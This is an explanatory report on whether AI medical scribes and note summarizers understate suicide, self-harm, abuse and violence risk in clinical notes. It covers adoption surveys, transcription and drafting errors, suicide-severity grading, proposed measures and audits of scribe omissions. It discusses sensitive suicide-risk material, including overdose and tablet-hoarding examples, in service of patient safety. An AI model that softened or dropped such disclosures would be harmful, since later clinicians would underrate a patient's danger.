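# Do AI medical scribes and note summarizers understate self-harm and violence risk?

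## How AI scribes and summarizers produce a clinical note

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text. A note summarizer condenses or rewrites notes already in the record, for example into a discharge summary or a plain-language version for the patient. Clinicians have adopted both mainly to spend less time typing. Both can also change what the next clinician learns from the record, which matters a great deal when the patient has talked about suicide, self-harm, abuse or hurting somebody else. A risk statement is anything a patient says or a clinician records on those subjects, including a denial. A patient's statement may last only five seconds in a fifteen-minute appointment. If it is missing from the note, or milder than what the patient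 said, a colleague who opens the record a week later is unlikely to notice.

### How widely clinicians use them

Most US hospitals now use an AI scribe in at least part of the hospital. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a survey that 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. After weighting the responses to represent hospitals nationally, it estimated that 73% used "ambient documentation", the usual trade name for AI scribes. Summarizers were less common. An estimated 34% of hospitals used AI to generate discharge summaries, 33% to summarize charts for the handover between nurses, and 26% to summarize them when a patient moved to another care setting. A hospital where one department uses a scribe may count the same in these figures as one where every doctor does. Surveys of individual doctors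 give lower numbers. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and early February, 28% of physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. The share using it for chart summaries was also 28%, up from 12% in 2024.

Estimates of how many British general practitioners (GPs) use AI scribes vary widely. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 598 GPs in September and October 2025 and found that 40% currently used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs a month earlier, found 14%. Neither sample appears to be random. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company, and their respondents were younger and more often male than the profession as a whole, though weighting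 for sex and role raised their figure only to 43%. They also cite a Nuffield Trust survey in which 28% of 2,108 respondents used AI tools of any kind, so 40% for scribes alone may well be too high. NHS England encourages the use of scribes. Its *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced a national registry of 19 suppliers in January and urged NHS organisations to use it.

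Canada has the best count of actual use, because a public agency paid for the licences. Canada Health Infoway (2026) enrolled 12,019 primary care clinicians in its scribe programme between June 2025 and February 2026. By the end, more than 7,400 of them used a scribe at least ten times a month, and the programme's monthly total had grown from 244,000 consultations to 1.22 million. The College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors* cites a 2026 national survey in which 28% of physicians of all kinds used a scribe.

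### From the recording to the record

Suppose a man in his forties sees his GP about back pain and poor sleep. Near the end, looking at the floor, he says that some nights he thinks about taking all his tablets at once, that he wouldn't do it because of his daughter, and that he did try once, at nineteen. He and the GP talk about it for a minute or two and agree on a follow-up appointment. His words could be lost at several points before the note enters his permanent record. Most of these points follow from how the software works, and researchers have measured the losses at only some of them.

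The clinician first decides whether to record the consultation. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* leaves it to clinicians to judge whether a scribe is appropriate in "highly sensitive conversations", and Glauser (2026) quotes a Canadian doctor who does not mention a scribe to patients in crisis. When clinicians decide against a scribe, they write the note themselves. A good share of the risk statements that do reach a scribe are therefore probably unexpected, made in appointments about something else, like this man's.

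NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists questions for buyers to ask about whether a product reduces background noise, boosts weak signals, cuts long silences, or removes stretches of audio not relevant to the interaction. A sentence that a patient mumbles towards the floor after a long pause is hard for any such process to handle. Audio recordings also miss silent answers, so if a GP asks about thoughts of self-harm and the patient shrugs, the recording contains only the question.

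Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, usually with a label for each speaker. One wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Derksen and colleagues mention clinicians' reports of scribes confusing "did" with "did not". In the man's case, transcribing "wouldn't" as "would" changes a thought he rejects into something close to an intention, and transcribing "did try" as "didn't try" turns a suicide attempt into a denial of one. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, cite word-error rates of 7% to 10% in notes made with speech recognition, with some clinically significant errors remaining after the clinician's review. Those rates come from earlier systems and are a poor guide to today's. But Togunwa and Platt add that modern scribes still make transcription errors and attribute speech to the wrong speaker,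 and they cite research that found error rates twice as high for Black speakers. Wrong attribution matters most when a parent, partner or interpreter is in the room, because a mother's remark about her own despair can be attributed to her son. Users in *Ambient AI in primary care* reported errors most often in consultations with several people present (38%).

The transcript next goes to the language model, together with instructions and a template. The template sets the headings of the note, such as history, examination, assessment and plan, and clinicians can often customise it. NHS England's guidance distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy text directly from the transcript, from abstractive ones, which combine information into new text. An abstractive scribe selects and rephrases information, so this step leaves the most room for loss. A template for a back-pain appointment may have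 no heading for risk, in which case the man's statement would have to go in a history that is mostly about his spine, where "poor sleep and low mood" would read well without it.

A scribe can also miss what the clinician thought but never said. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, point out that a clinician documents what was considered as well as what was discussed, whereas a scribe has only the conversation to work from. When suicide did not come up explicitly, they expect the draft to leave out safety language altogether. They also note that "patient denies suicidal ideation" implies that the clinician asked and the patient said no, while "patient does not endorse suicidal ideation" leaves open whether anybody asked. A psychiatrist may choose the second wording on purpose, but nothing in the transcript would lead a scribe to the same choice. This is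 an opinion article by two psychiatrists, who measured none of these effects, but the reasoning holds for any tool that works mainly from a transcript.

The same limit affects the mental status examination, the part of a psychiatric note that describes how the patient looked, moved, spoke and thought. Psychiatrists mostly don't say their findings aloud, as surgeons tend to ("abdomen soft"). Roth and Ayers observe that scribes fill in this section anyway, by inferring it from the words. A transcript would not include the man's lowered eyes, and a draft might still describe his manner as unremarkable.

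The draft then appears on the clinician's screen for correction and signature. NHS England requires the user to check every draft and holds them responsible for what enters the record. This check is the main safeguard, and it happens at the last point when the GP still remembers the conversation. Roth and Ayers describe how clinicians, who used to write the sentence about safety themselves, now have to notice when it is missing. Some products write the approved text straight into the record. Others, as *Beyond human ears* describes, leave the clinician to transfer it by hand, which creates another chance to omit a paragraph.

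NHS England's information governance guidance allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. There are good privacy reasons for deleting them, but afterwards nobody can compare the man's note with what he said.

Scribes can also use the note to draft referral letters, suggest clinical codes and fill in other parts of the record. Of the current users who described their use to Derksen and colleagues, 28% mentioned letters, referrals or messages to patients. Togunwa and Platt trace the same text into quality dashboards, decision-support alerts and the models that hospitals use to predict risk. If the GP refers the man to a pain clinic and the software writes the letter from a note that omits his overdose thoughts, the clinic may prescribe him a larger supply of tablets.

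### How a summarizer differs

Unlike a scribe, a summarizer works from written records, which might include forty notes by a dozen people over six years, along with letters and test results. It doesn't have to process audio or identify speakers, but any error a scribe made in an earlier note is part of its source material.

Summarizing a record is difficult because it requires choosing among entries and tracking when each was true. A record may hold a suicide attempt from 2009, a nurse's entry from Tuesday night about thoughts of self-harm, and a doctor's entry from Wednesday morning that the patient denies them. A discharge summary that keeps only Wednesday's entry reports the denial accurately but omits the earlier attempt and Tuesday's disclosure. Clinicians also copy old text into new notes, so the same denial can appear ten times and the disclosure only once. A summary that reflects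 what appears most often will favour the denial. Patient versions face further pressure because the person who requests one usually wants it to be short, simple and kind.

A summarizer's output is easier to check than a scribe's because the source notes stay in the record, so a reviewer can compare them with the summary even years later. A scribe's audio has often been deleted by then. NHS England notes that scribes can also draw on existing health records, so a single draft can contain the errors of both kinds of software.

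### Harmlessness training and content filters

Many scribes and summarizers run on general-purpose language models from large AI developers. Those models have safety measures designed mainly for public chatbots, and two of these measures could plausibly affect a clinical note.

Harmlessness training takes place before any hospital uses the model. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples and ratings of its answers, which come from people or from another model that applies written rules. For requests about subjects such as suicide methods or violence, the ratings favour refusals, cautious answers or referrals to help. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. Those adjustments remain when a scribe company gives the model a transcript to summarize. If they affected a note, they would do so at the drafting step,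 and the only trace would be in the wording or a missing sentence.

A content filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that scores text for categories such as self-harm or violence and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. It can check the transcript before the model receives it or the draft note after the model writes it. The clinician is more likely to notice a block than a change of wording, because a block may produce an error message or no note at all. The company that runs the service can often loosen a filter or turn it off for medical customers. It can't turn off a model's harmlessness training in the same way, although careful instructions can change how the model responds.

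NHS England's guidance also describes separate "guardrails" that keep a scribe within its intended use, for example by stopping a user from asking it to suggest diagnoses.

### What clinicians record about risk

Clinicians use "suicidality" to cover suicidal thoughts, plans, intent and behaviour, and a good note records each separately. Thoughts may be passive (wishing not to wake up) or active (thinking of killing oneself). A plan concerns how, when and where, and whether the person has the means at hand. Intent is the extent to which the person expects to act. Behaviour includes attempts, preparations such as collecting tablets, and self-harm without a wish to die. Past attempts belong in the note even when they are decades old, because they raise later risk. The note should also include protective factors, which hold a person back, such as the man's daughter. It should record denials too,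 because the next reader can see from "denies plan or intent" that somebody asked.

For abuse and neglect, clinicians record who did what to whom, when it happened, whether the patient disclosed it or the clinician suspects it, and whether a child or dependent adult is still exposed. Ongoing exposure can trigger a safeguarding referral, which is a report to the services that protect people at risk. For threats to others, the note should include the patient's words, the intended victim's name if the patient gave it, any plan, and any access to weapons. In some places, a threat against a named person can create a legal duty to act, though general anger usually would not.

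The College of Family Physicians of Canada says behavioural health providers have reported that AI scribes can have trouble capturing suicide risk assessments. It gives no figure for how often this happens.

Graded scales make some of these distinctions explicit. The widely used Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), developed by Kelly Posner and colleagues, sorts suicidal thoughts into five levels of increasing severity.

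| Level | What the patient reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead or not to wake up |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself, with no method in mind |
| 3 | Thoughts that include a method, without a specific plan or any intent to act |
| 4 | Thoughts with some intent to act, without a specific plan |
| 5 | Thoughts with a specific plan and intent to carry it out |

The scale has separate parts for the intensity of the thoughts (how often they come, how long they last, how well the person can control them) and for behaviour. The behaviour part distinguishes between actual attempts, interrupted attempts, attempts the person broke off, and preparations.

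The man with back pain is at level 3 because he has a method in mind but says he would not act. A note that recorded "occasional thoughts of not wanting to be here" would put him at level 1. His suicide attempt at nineteen belongs under behaviour, so a note could record his present thoughts accurately and still omit the attempt.

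## What it means for a note to understate a risk

A workable definition is that a note understates a risk when a competent clinician who reads only the note would infer less risk than the same clinician would infer from the source. The source is the consultation for a scribe, and the set of records being condensed for a summarizer. By this definition, "Occasional thoughts of not wanting to be here" understates the risk to the man with back pain. The line is true, but a colleague who read only that line would think him safer than one who had heard him talk about the tablets.

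The conversation a note is based on can itself be misleading. If a patient who has decided to die tells the doctor he has no suicidal thoughts, "denies suicidal thoughts" is an accurate note. The way clinicians ask can also hide risk. For *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, McCabe, Bergen and colleagues (2023) filmed 46 assessments in an English emergency department, all of people who had come in because of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Questions phrased to invite a "no", such as those about "any" plans, led to a disclosure 8% of the time, compared with 65% for questions phrased to invite a "yes". A scribe that accurately recorded the denials would not have understated what the patients said, even though some of them could have been at greater risk than their notes suggested.

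### The forms it takes

All the lines in this table are invented.

| Form | The patient's words | The faulty line in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I took an overdose when I was nineteen." | (nothing) |
| Softening | "I'd planned the overdose for Sunday." | "Low mood." |
| Narrowing | "I think about suicide, and last week I started saving up my tablets." | "Reports suicidal thoughts." |
| Negation | "I can't say I wouldn't do it." | "Says he would not do it." |
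| Wrong time | "He's been hitting me since the summer." | "Past history of domestic violence." |
| Wrong person | "I told my brother I'd stab him." | "Brother has threatened to stab him." |
| Misplacement | "I still think about jumping." | "Thinks about jumping", under social history, after housing and hobbies. |

A statement can be softened so much that it is effectively omitted. "Low mood" keeps something of the planned overdose, but no reader could infer suicide from it. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), an automated measure of what summaries leave out, counts a fact as omitted if any part of it is missing, even the "severe" in "severe pain". Under that rule, every softening is an omission. This works for detecting omissions, but a count made this way doesn't distinguish a missing disclosure from a missing adjective. It is more informative to treat a statement as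 kept when the reader can still tell what it was about, and to measure any loss of severity separately. By that standard, replacing the planned overdose with "low mood" is an omission.

Narrowing a disclosure can make the patient look safer. "Reports suicidal thoughts", for example, leaves out the saved tablets, which are preparatory behaviour. Narrowing a denial instead makes the note less reassuring than what the patient said. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) documents one such change, from "no suicidality" to no suicidal thoughts. A note understates risk when it widens a denial. Of the 46 closed questions from the emergency department that McCabe and colleagues analysed, 18 covered only a short period, such as "overnight" or "at the moment". If a patient says no to a question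 about tonight and the note reads "denies suicidal plans", the note records a broader denial than the patient gave.

Errors of negation, time and person are a long-standing problem. *ContextD*, a paper on Dutch clinical records, describes an earlier rule-based program called ConText that checked whether each medical condition in a note was negated, whether it was recent, and whether it belonged to the patient. Psychiatric wording makes negations easy to misread. *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models* lists phrases typical of one German hospital's admission notes, including suicidal intent "(not) clearly ruled out", where the word "not" determines whether the note warns of a risk or rules it out.

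Errors about timing can change what a clinician does next. *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive* describes a version of the Columbia scale that rates patients as high risk if they showed suicidal behaviour within the past three months, and moderate risk if it was longer ago. If a note records an attempt without its date, the reader has to guess which level applies. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) reports a timing error from simulated interviews at a Berlin hospital. The simulated patient's relationship had ended five or six months earlier, close to the start of her depression. The software transcribed "months" as "years", and the report no longer linked the breakup to her depression.

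A note can understate a risk by putting a fact in the wrong place, and this kind of loss is the hardest to count because the fact is still in the note. In another of the Berlin reports, the software put "brief thoughts about non-existence" under psychiatric history, between a list of unusual experiences the patient had denied and a line about their mother's depression. A word search would find the phrase, but a doctor in a hurry might miss it. Eye-tracking research cited in *Clinicians’ Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters* found that clinicians read some parts of a record fully and overlook others, so a fair test has to check where a statement appears in the note as well as whether it is there.

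### What a note may properly leave out

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, accept that any summary has to leave out some of its source. They class an omission as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. That test suits risk statements well. The GP can leave out the pauses, how the man came to think of his tablets, and most of what he said about his daughter, but has to include his thought of taking them all at once because it affects how many tablets anyone should prescribe him.

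Other tests of importance suit risk less well. Schumacher and colleagues weight each missing fact by its bearing on the possible diagnoses. In their example, a patient's fondness for iceberg lettuce is trivial until the doctor suspects a Listeria infection. But a threat against a brother, made during an appointment about tiredness, may not alter any diagnosis, so this weighting could treat it as a minor detail. *OmitEHR* (2026) instead learns what matters from the sentences that hospital doctors chose to carry into their own summaries of a patient's stay. This captures a great deal of clinical judgment with little effort, but it would also capture bad habits. If doctors in the past tended to leave out abuse, a model that learned from them would rank abuse as unimportant.

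Clinicians sometimes leave information out of a note, or word it mildly, on purpose. Suppose a woman tells her GP that her husband hits her and that he knows the passcode to her phone. Roth and Ayers note that patients in the United States have had a right of direct access to their clinical notes since 2021. A husband with his wife's passcode may be able to read hers too. The GP might put the disclosure in a restricted part of the record, or keep it out of the note and tell the safeguarding lead directly. Roth and Ayers also describe a psychiatrist who writes "cluster B traits" rather than "borderline personality disorder" because the patient is still coming to terms with the diagnosis, and a scribe that substitutes the more exact term without marking the change. In these cases the clinician has decided what the next reader should learn, and software that follows that decision has not understated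 anything. The definition therefore needs an exception for anything the clinician chose to leave out or tone down. An evaluator can't tell from the note alone whether an omission was deliberate, because only the clinician knows.

If a patient said she had no thoughts of harming her baby and the note omits this, the reader can't tell whether anyone asked. The omission doesn't make the risk look lower than the source supports, but it can lead to a repeated assessment, or to a colleague assuming that the question was covered. The prompt that produced some of the best notes in Asgari and colleagues' tests told the model to include "ALL important negations" that the clinician had elicited. Any count of what a scribe keeps should include denials, preferably reported separately from disclosures, since a tool could score well by preserving every denial and dropping the disclosures.

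Inventing a denial is worse than omitting one. If a scribe writes "denies suicidal ideation" when nobody raised the subject, the error counts as both a hallucination and an understatement of risk, because it makes the patient look safer.

### Hard cases

Hendrick and Carlat (2026) warn in *How to Use AI Scribes in Psychiatry* that a scribe could turn "I sometimes wonder if life is worth it" into active suicidal ideation. It is as easy to imagine a scribe understating the sentence as "feeling low". The sentence is slightly milder than the lowest item on the Columbia scale, a wish to be dead. But it fits an older set of five questions by the psychiatrist Eugene Paykel, reproduced in *Changes in the lifetime prevalence of suicidal feelings and thoughts*, which starts with feeling that life is not worth living and then moves to wishing to be dead. The sentence is therefore a risk statement of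 the mildest kind, and the safest note quotes the patient's own words.

Overstatement of this sort does happen. In one of the Berlin interviews, the clinician recorded passive death wishes without suicidal thoughts or plans, but the AI report read "Suicidality is present". In the next, the clinician recorded suicidal thoughts with overdose as the method and judged that the patient had credibly distanced herself from acting on them. Gülegen and colleagues show that the AI report kept the thoughts but left out both the method and the distancing. Leaving out the method makes her look safer, while leaving out the distancing makes her look more acutely at risk. These errors don't cancel out for a reader deciding about her medication, who needs to know that she had thought of overdosing.

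Many patients answer questions about suicidal thoughts with neither a yes nor a no. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, examined 83 exchanges about suicidal thoughts in British outpatient psychiatry and found that patients answered about a quarter of the questions with a story. One woman, crying, told her psychiatrist, "I would like it all to stop sometimes". In the emergency department study, a man who was asked whether he would attempt suicide again replied that he would like to say no but couldn't guarantee it. Recording his answer as "denies intent" would seriously understate it, and "reports intent" would also be wrong. A template with a yes/no field for suicidal thoughts forces one of these errors.

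A transcript can be misleading when a speaker is sarcastic or exaggerating. Suppose a teenager who is asked about self-harm rolls his eyes and says, "Oh no, never, I'm having a wonderful time." The transcript a scribe works from contains only an emphatic denial. A tired mother's "I'll kill those kids if they don't tidy up" reads as a threat in the transcript, though she doesn't mean it as one. A note should be judged against what a clinician in the room would have understood, so even a note that records a denial verbatim can understate the risk. If the clinician was unsure, the note should include both the patient's words and the clinician's doubt.

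If a man says he is going to kill his neighbour, and ten minutes later says he was just angry and would never do it, the note has to contain both statements. A note that records only the withdrawal, as "no thoughts of harming others", understates the risk, and one that records only the threat overstates it. A similar issue arises in assessing suicidal thoughts. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), the scale's validation study, rated the worst suicidal thoughts a person had ever had as well as current ones. Among adolescents who had recently attempted suicide, the worst-point rating predicted further attempts during the study. This finding may not carry over to threats against others, but it suggests that a later, calmer statement shouldn't erase an earlier one.

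When a relative discloses a risk, the note has to record who said it. A mother tells the doctor that her son has been giving his things away, and the son says he is fine. A scribe might drop her remark because he contradicted it, or attribute it to him, which would make it look as if he had disclosed it himself. Asgari and colleagues' prompt addressed this with the instruction to "always identify source if not the patient". The Columbia scale is also designed to take in information from family members. His denial and her account are two risk statements, and the note needs both, unless she asked the doctor to keep hers from him and the doctor agreed.

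### Three kinds of claim in one note

The comparisons so far have mostly been between a note and what someone said, which Roth and Ayers argue covers only part of a psychiatric note. A scribe writes a narrative of what the patient reported, a mental status examination, and an assessment with a plan, all in the same confident prose. Roth and Ayers sort these parts by the evidence behind each claim rather than by the software's inner workings, because the clinician who signs the note can't inspect those.

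The narrative is based on speech, so an evaluator can largely confirm or refute it using the recording. All seven forms in the table apply to the narrative, and the evaluator can check for them line by line.

A scribe infers the mental status examination largely from words, and the recording is often the wrong source for judging that section. Understatement here must mean a finding milder than what the clinician observed, such as "calm, good eye contact" for a patient who never looked up. Roth and Ayers advise clinicians to write down, soon after the appointment and ideally before reading the draft, what the recording can't capture. Those notes would also give an evaluator something to compare the draft with. A system with a camera could report eye contact more accurately, but its finding would still be a machine's inference in a section that readers take for direct observation. Roth and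 Ayers want labels showing which content the software transcribed and which it inferred. Where the input can't support a finding, they would have the tool leave the field empty or flag it for the clinician. That seems right for risk, because a reader is more likely to ask about an empty field than about an invented "calm".

A patient's manner and silences matter because patients often deny risk unconvincingly. McCabe and colleagues examined 20 reassuring answers that emergency department patients gave to questions that invited reassurance. They classed 7 as disengaged because they showed at least three signs such as a flat voice, an averted gaze or a bare "no" followed by silence. A note that reads "denies thoughts of self-harm" would match the words of all 20 answers but leave out those signs. Their 2017 study also cites research in which psychiatrists' written predictions identified about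 23% of later suicide attempts, while their frowning and longer gazes at the patient predicted around 90%. The 90% figure is surprisingly high and comes from a single study, so it deserves caution. If even part of the effect is real, clinicians notice signs of risk that they don't put into words.

An assessment is a judgment, so a transcript can't show whether it is right. If the GP told the man, "I'm worried about you," and the draft reads "low risk", the draft understates the GP's view. If the GP expressed no view, the software made up any risk level in the draft. An assessment can also understate a risk that the narrative describes in full. For example, a note might include the overdose thoughts and the attempt at nineteen but give only "mechanical back pain, physiotherapy" as the assessment.

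Errors can also pass from one part of a note to the next. In a hypothetical example from Roth and Ayers, a severely depressed patient is visibly slowed down but answers coherently. The software infers "normal psychomotor activity" from the answers and then writes an assessment that fits outpatient care. The two statements support each other, and the clinician reads a plausible note that makes the patient seem less ill than they are.

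The boundaries are also less clear than the scheme suggests. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with the translation, but the paper warns that the same phrasing may imply a question nobody asked. Roth and Ayers would call that line reported speech, yet it already contains some interpretation. The scheme is still useful for measurement, because it shows which parts of a note an evaluator can score against a transcript and which need the clinician's own account.

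### Three measures

A statement in the transcript counts as kept if a reader of the note could tell what it was about, whom it concerned, whether the speaker affirmed or denied it, and whether it was current.

**Risk recall** = risk statements kept ÷ risk statements made

**Severity shift** = mean grade in the note − mean grade in the source

**Differential omission** = omission rate of risk statements ÷ omission rate of other facts of equal clinical importance

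The dataset below is invented and holds one risk statement from each of eight consultations. The grades are the Columbia scale's five levels of suicidal thoughts, with 0 for a note that mentions no such thoughts. The last three statements have no grade because they concern past behaviour, abuse and a denial.

| Statement in the consultation | Grade | Line in the note | Grade | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
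| "I think about taking all my tablets, but I wouldn't." | 3 | "Occasional thoughts of not wanting to be here" | 1 | Yes |
| "I wish I just wouldn't wake up." | 1 | "Suicidal thoughts" | 2 | Yes |
| "I've picked the day and the place, and I'm going to do it." | 5 | "Suicidal, with specific plan and intent" | 5 | Yes |
| "I keep thinking about killing myself." | 2 | "Low mood" | 0 | No |
| "I think I'll probably kill myself. I don't know how yet." | 4 | "Suicidal thoughts, no plan" | 2 | Yes |
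| "I took an overdose at nineteen." | – | (nothing) | – | No |
| "My husband choked me last week." | – | "Stress at home" | – | No |
| "No, I'd never hurt the baby." | – | "Denies thoughts of harming baby" | – | Yes |

The notes keep five of the eight statements, so risk recall is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. If the denial is not counted, recall falls to 4 ÷ 7, or about 57%.

The five graded statements average 3.0 in the consultations (15 ÷ 5) and 2.0 in the notes (10 ÷ 5), a severity shift of −1.0. This calculation must count the lost statement as 0. If an evaluator averaged only the four statements that survived in the notes, their mean would be 2.5 and the shift would appear to be −0.5, half its real size, so the software would be rewarded for deleting a statement. The mean also hides that three grades fell by two levels while one rose by one. A tool that exaggerated risk as often as it softened it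 could have a mean shift of zero while misstating the risk for most patients, so evaluators should report the number of rises and falls alongside the mean.

The mean also treats every step on the scale as equal, which is probably wrong. In the Columbia scale's validation study, adolescents who started at one of the top two levels, where there is some intent to act, had higher odds of attempting suicide during the study. A fall from 4 to 3 moves the rating out of those top two levels, unlike a fall from 2 to 1. The scale also doesn't grade abuse or threats to others, so those need their own scales or a count of the details lost.

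Measuring differential omission requires a comparison group. Suppose the same eight consultations contained 40 other facts that clinicians rated as equally important, such as drug allergies and chest pain, and the notes omitted five of them, or 12.5%. The notes omitted three of the eight risk statements, or 37.5%, which is 3.0 times the rate for comparable facts. Schumacher and colleagues offer a precedent for matching facts by importance, since they sort them into critical, important and other before scoring what is missing. With numbers this small, one more omitted risk statement would raise the ratio to 4.0. The ratio also doesn't show how much the scribe omits overall, since a scribe that omitted half of all risk statements and half of all other facts would score 1.0, the same as one that omitted 5% of each.

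Of the three, differential omission is the most relevant to whether harmlessness training or content filters play a part. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the tool omits all kinds of information at similar rates, while a ratio well above 1 would show that something about risk statements makes them more likely to be omitted. The cause might still be ordinary, such as patients mumbling them at the end of an appointment.

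## How often AI-written notes leave things out

Differential omission compares how often AI notes leave out risk statements with how often they leave out other important facts, so measuring it requires an omission rate for those other facts. At least eight studies since 2024 have audited AI notes for errors, and most found that omissions were the most common kind. The omission rates they report vary widely. Some studies count notes, some count sentences and some count errors, and reviewers also differ on what a note should contain.

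### Audits of AI scribes

The audit closest to ordinary practice is *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to try a scribe in July and August 2024, and they rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts. In 64 of the rated drafts (18%), the physician noticed that the scribe had left out something they would have written. Hallucinations appeared in 11.5% of the rated drafts.

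The physicians also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Of the 64 omissions, 45 scored 1 or 2 and seven scored 4 or 5. Nineteen drafts had an error of any type scored 4 or 5. Taylor and colleagues describe the other 94.7% as free from significant errors, including any draft whose worst error was a moderately harmful omission, scored 3.

The 18% figure is probably too low. The physicians judged their own patients' notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they could not count anything they had forgotten or missed. The survey also asked about information they "would have included", so leaving out a patient's remark about her husband's temper would not count as an error if the physician would not have written it down. No psychiatrists took part. The published example closest to a safeguarding matter is a scribe's failure to record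 a discussion of home safety and a recommendation of assisted living. The physician scored this omission 3.

Most other audits use scripted or acted consultations, where the auditor knows exactly what everybody said. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read scripted encounters aloud to two commercial scribes and flagged errors in the notes, and two reviewers sorted the errors by type. There were 127 errors in all, and omissions made up 83% of one product's and 54% of the other's. For *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated appointments to five scribes and graded the notes against a list of key elements for each case. Omissions made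 up 76% of the errors. In an earlier study, *Using ChatGPT-4 to create structured medical notes*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) found nearly 24 errors per case, 86% of them omissions. They gave transcripts to a general chatbot rather than testing a commercial scribe, so their result is now mostly of historical interest.

The share of errors that are omissions doesn't show how much a scribe leaves out. A scribe that makes twenty errors in a note, ten of them omissions, has a lower share (50%) than one that makes only two errors, both omissions (100%), but it leaves out five times as much. Fox and colleagues also cite Anderson and colleagues' overall error rate, 26.3% of note elements. If about three quarters of those errors were omissions, the scribes left out roughly one key element in five.

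Asgari and colleagues got a far smaller number by counting sentences. Fifty doctors annotated notes written by language models and found omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences and hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences. At that omission rate, a 200-sentence consultation would contain about seven sentences with something missing from the note. Much of any consultation is greeting, repetition and small talk that nobody expects to find in a note, so counting every sentence gives a lower percentage than checking for a list of key elements. The research team was also affiliated with Tortus AI, which makes a scribe.

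Comparisons of products also found that omissions were common, but they gave no usable rate. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven scribes on eight recorded scenarios and found that omissions were the main type of error. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played four recorded appointments to six scribes. They rated all six products' notes good to excellent, but no product was consistently free of errors, and omissions were among the usual ones. A high quality rating is therefore weak evidence that a note is complete. Ha and colleagues also found that side conversations and extra speakers made notes less accurate, which is a concern for any disclosure made with a parent or partner in the room.

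All these audits classify errors by type, not by subject. A missing suicide plan and a missing knee injury would both count as omissions, so none of the audits gives a separate rate for risk statements.

### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues also published a new audit in August 2026, which they call a census. They work for Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, but they used none of its products in the study. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American appointments, and the team wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two versions of nearly every note, which brought the total to 565.

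Language models did almost all of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 checked every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and discarded those it considered unimportant, leaving 5,898. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every remaining error. After a third model settled disagreements, 618 errors remained.

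At least one error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Different searches often found the same error, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors. The scribes had no access to patient records, and some invented names, sexes and dates that a clinic's system would normally have supplied. Excluding those inventions lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. Rates for individual products ranged from 21% to 42%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them. Two scribes worked from audio, while the third received a ready-made transcript and so could not make transcription errors.

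Some of the errors closely resemble errors in psychiatric notes. In ten telephone consultations, two of the scribes recorded a physical examination that could not have happened. Roth and Ayers describe the same error in the mental status examination, where a scribe fills in a section that the conversation can't support. The third scribe often left out the diagnosis that the clinician had just told the patient. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the product's note format, because the omissions appeared in both versions of its notes and the other two scribes made no errors in that category. A format with no place for risk could omit suicidal thoughts in the same way, even if safety training played no part.

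The census gives no rate for risk statements either. Fox and colleagues sorted the findings into 17 groups with similar descriptions. None of the groups, and none of the examples they give from each, concerns suicide, self-harm, abuse or safeguarding. The closest is a group of ten findings, from four consultations, in which a scribe softened an urgent warning into routine follow-up. In one, the clinician told the patient to get in touch urgently about sudden weight gain, but the note listed it as a reason to book an ordinary appointment. If the GP told the man with back pain to ring at once if he felt close to taking the tablets, the same error would leave a colleague reading only that he was due back in a fortnight.

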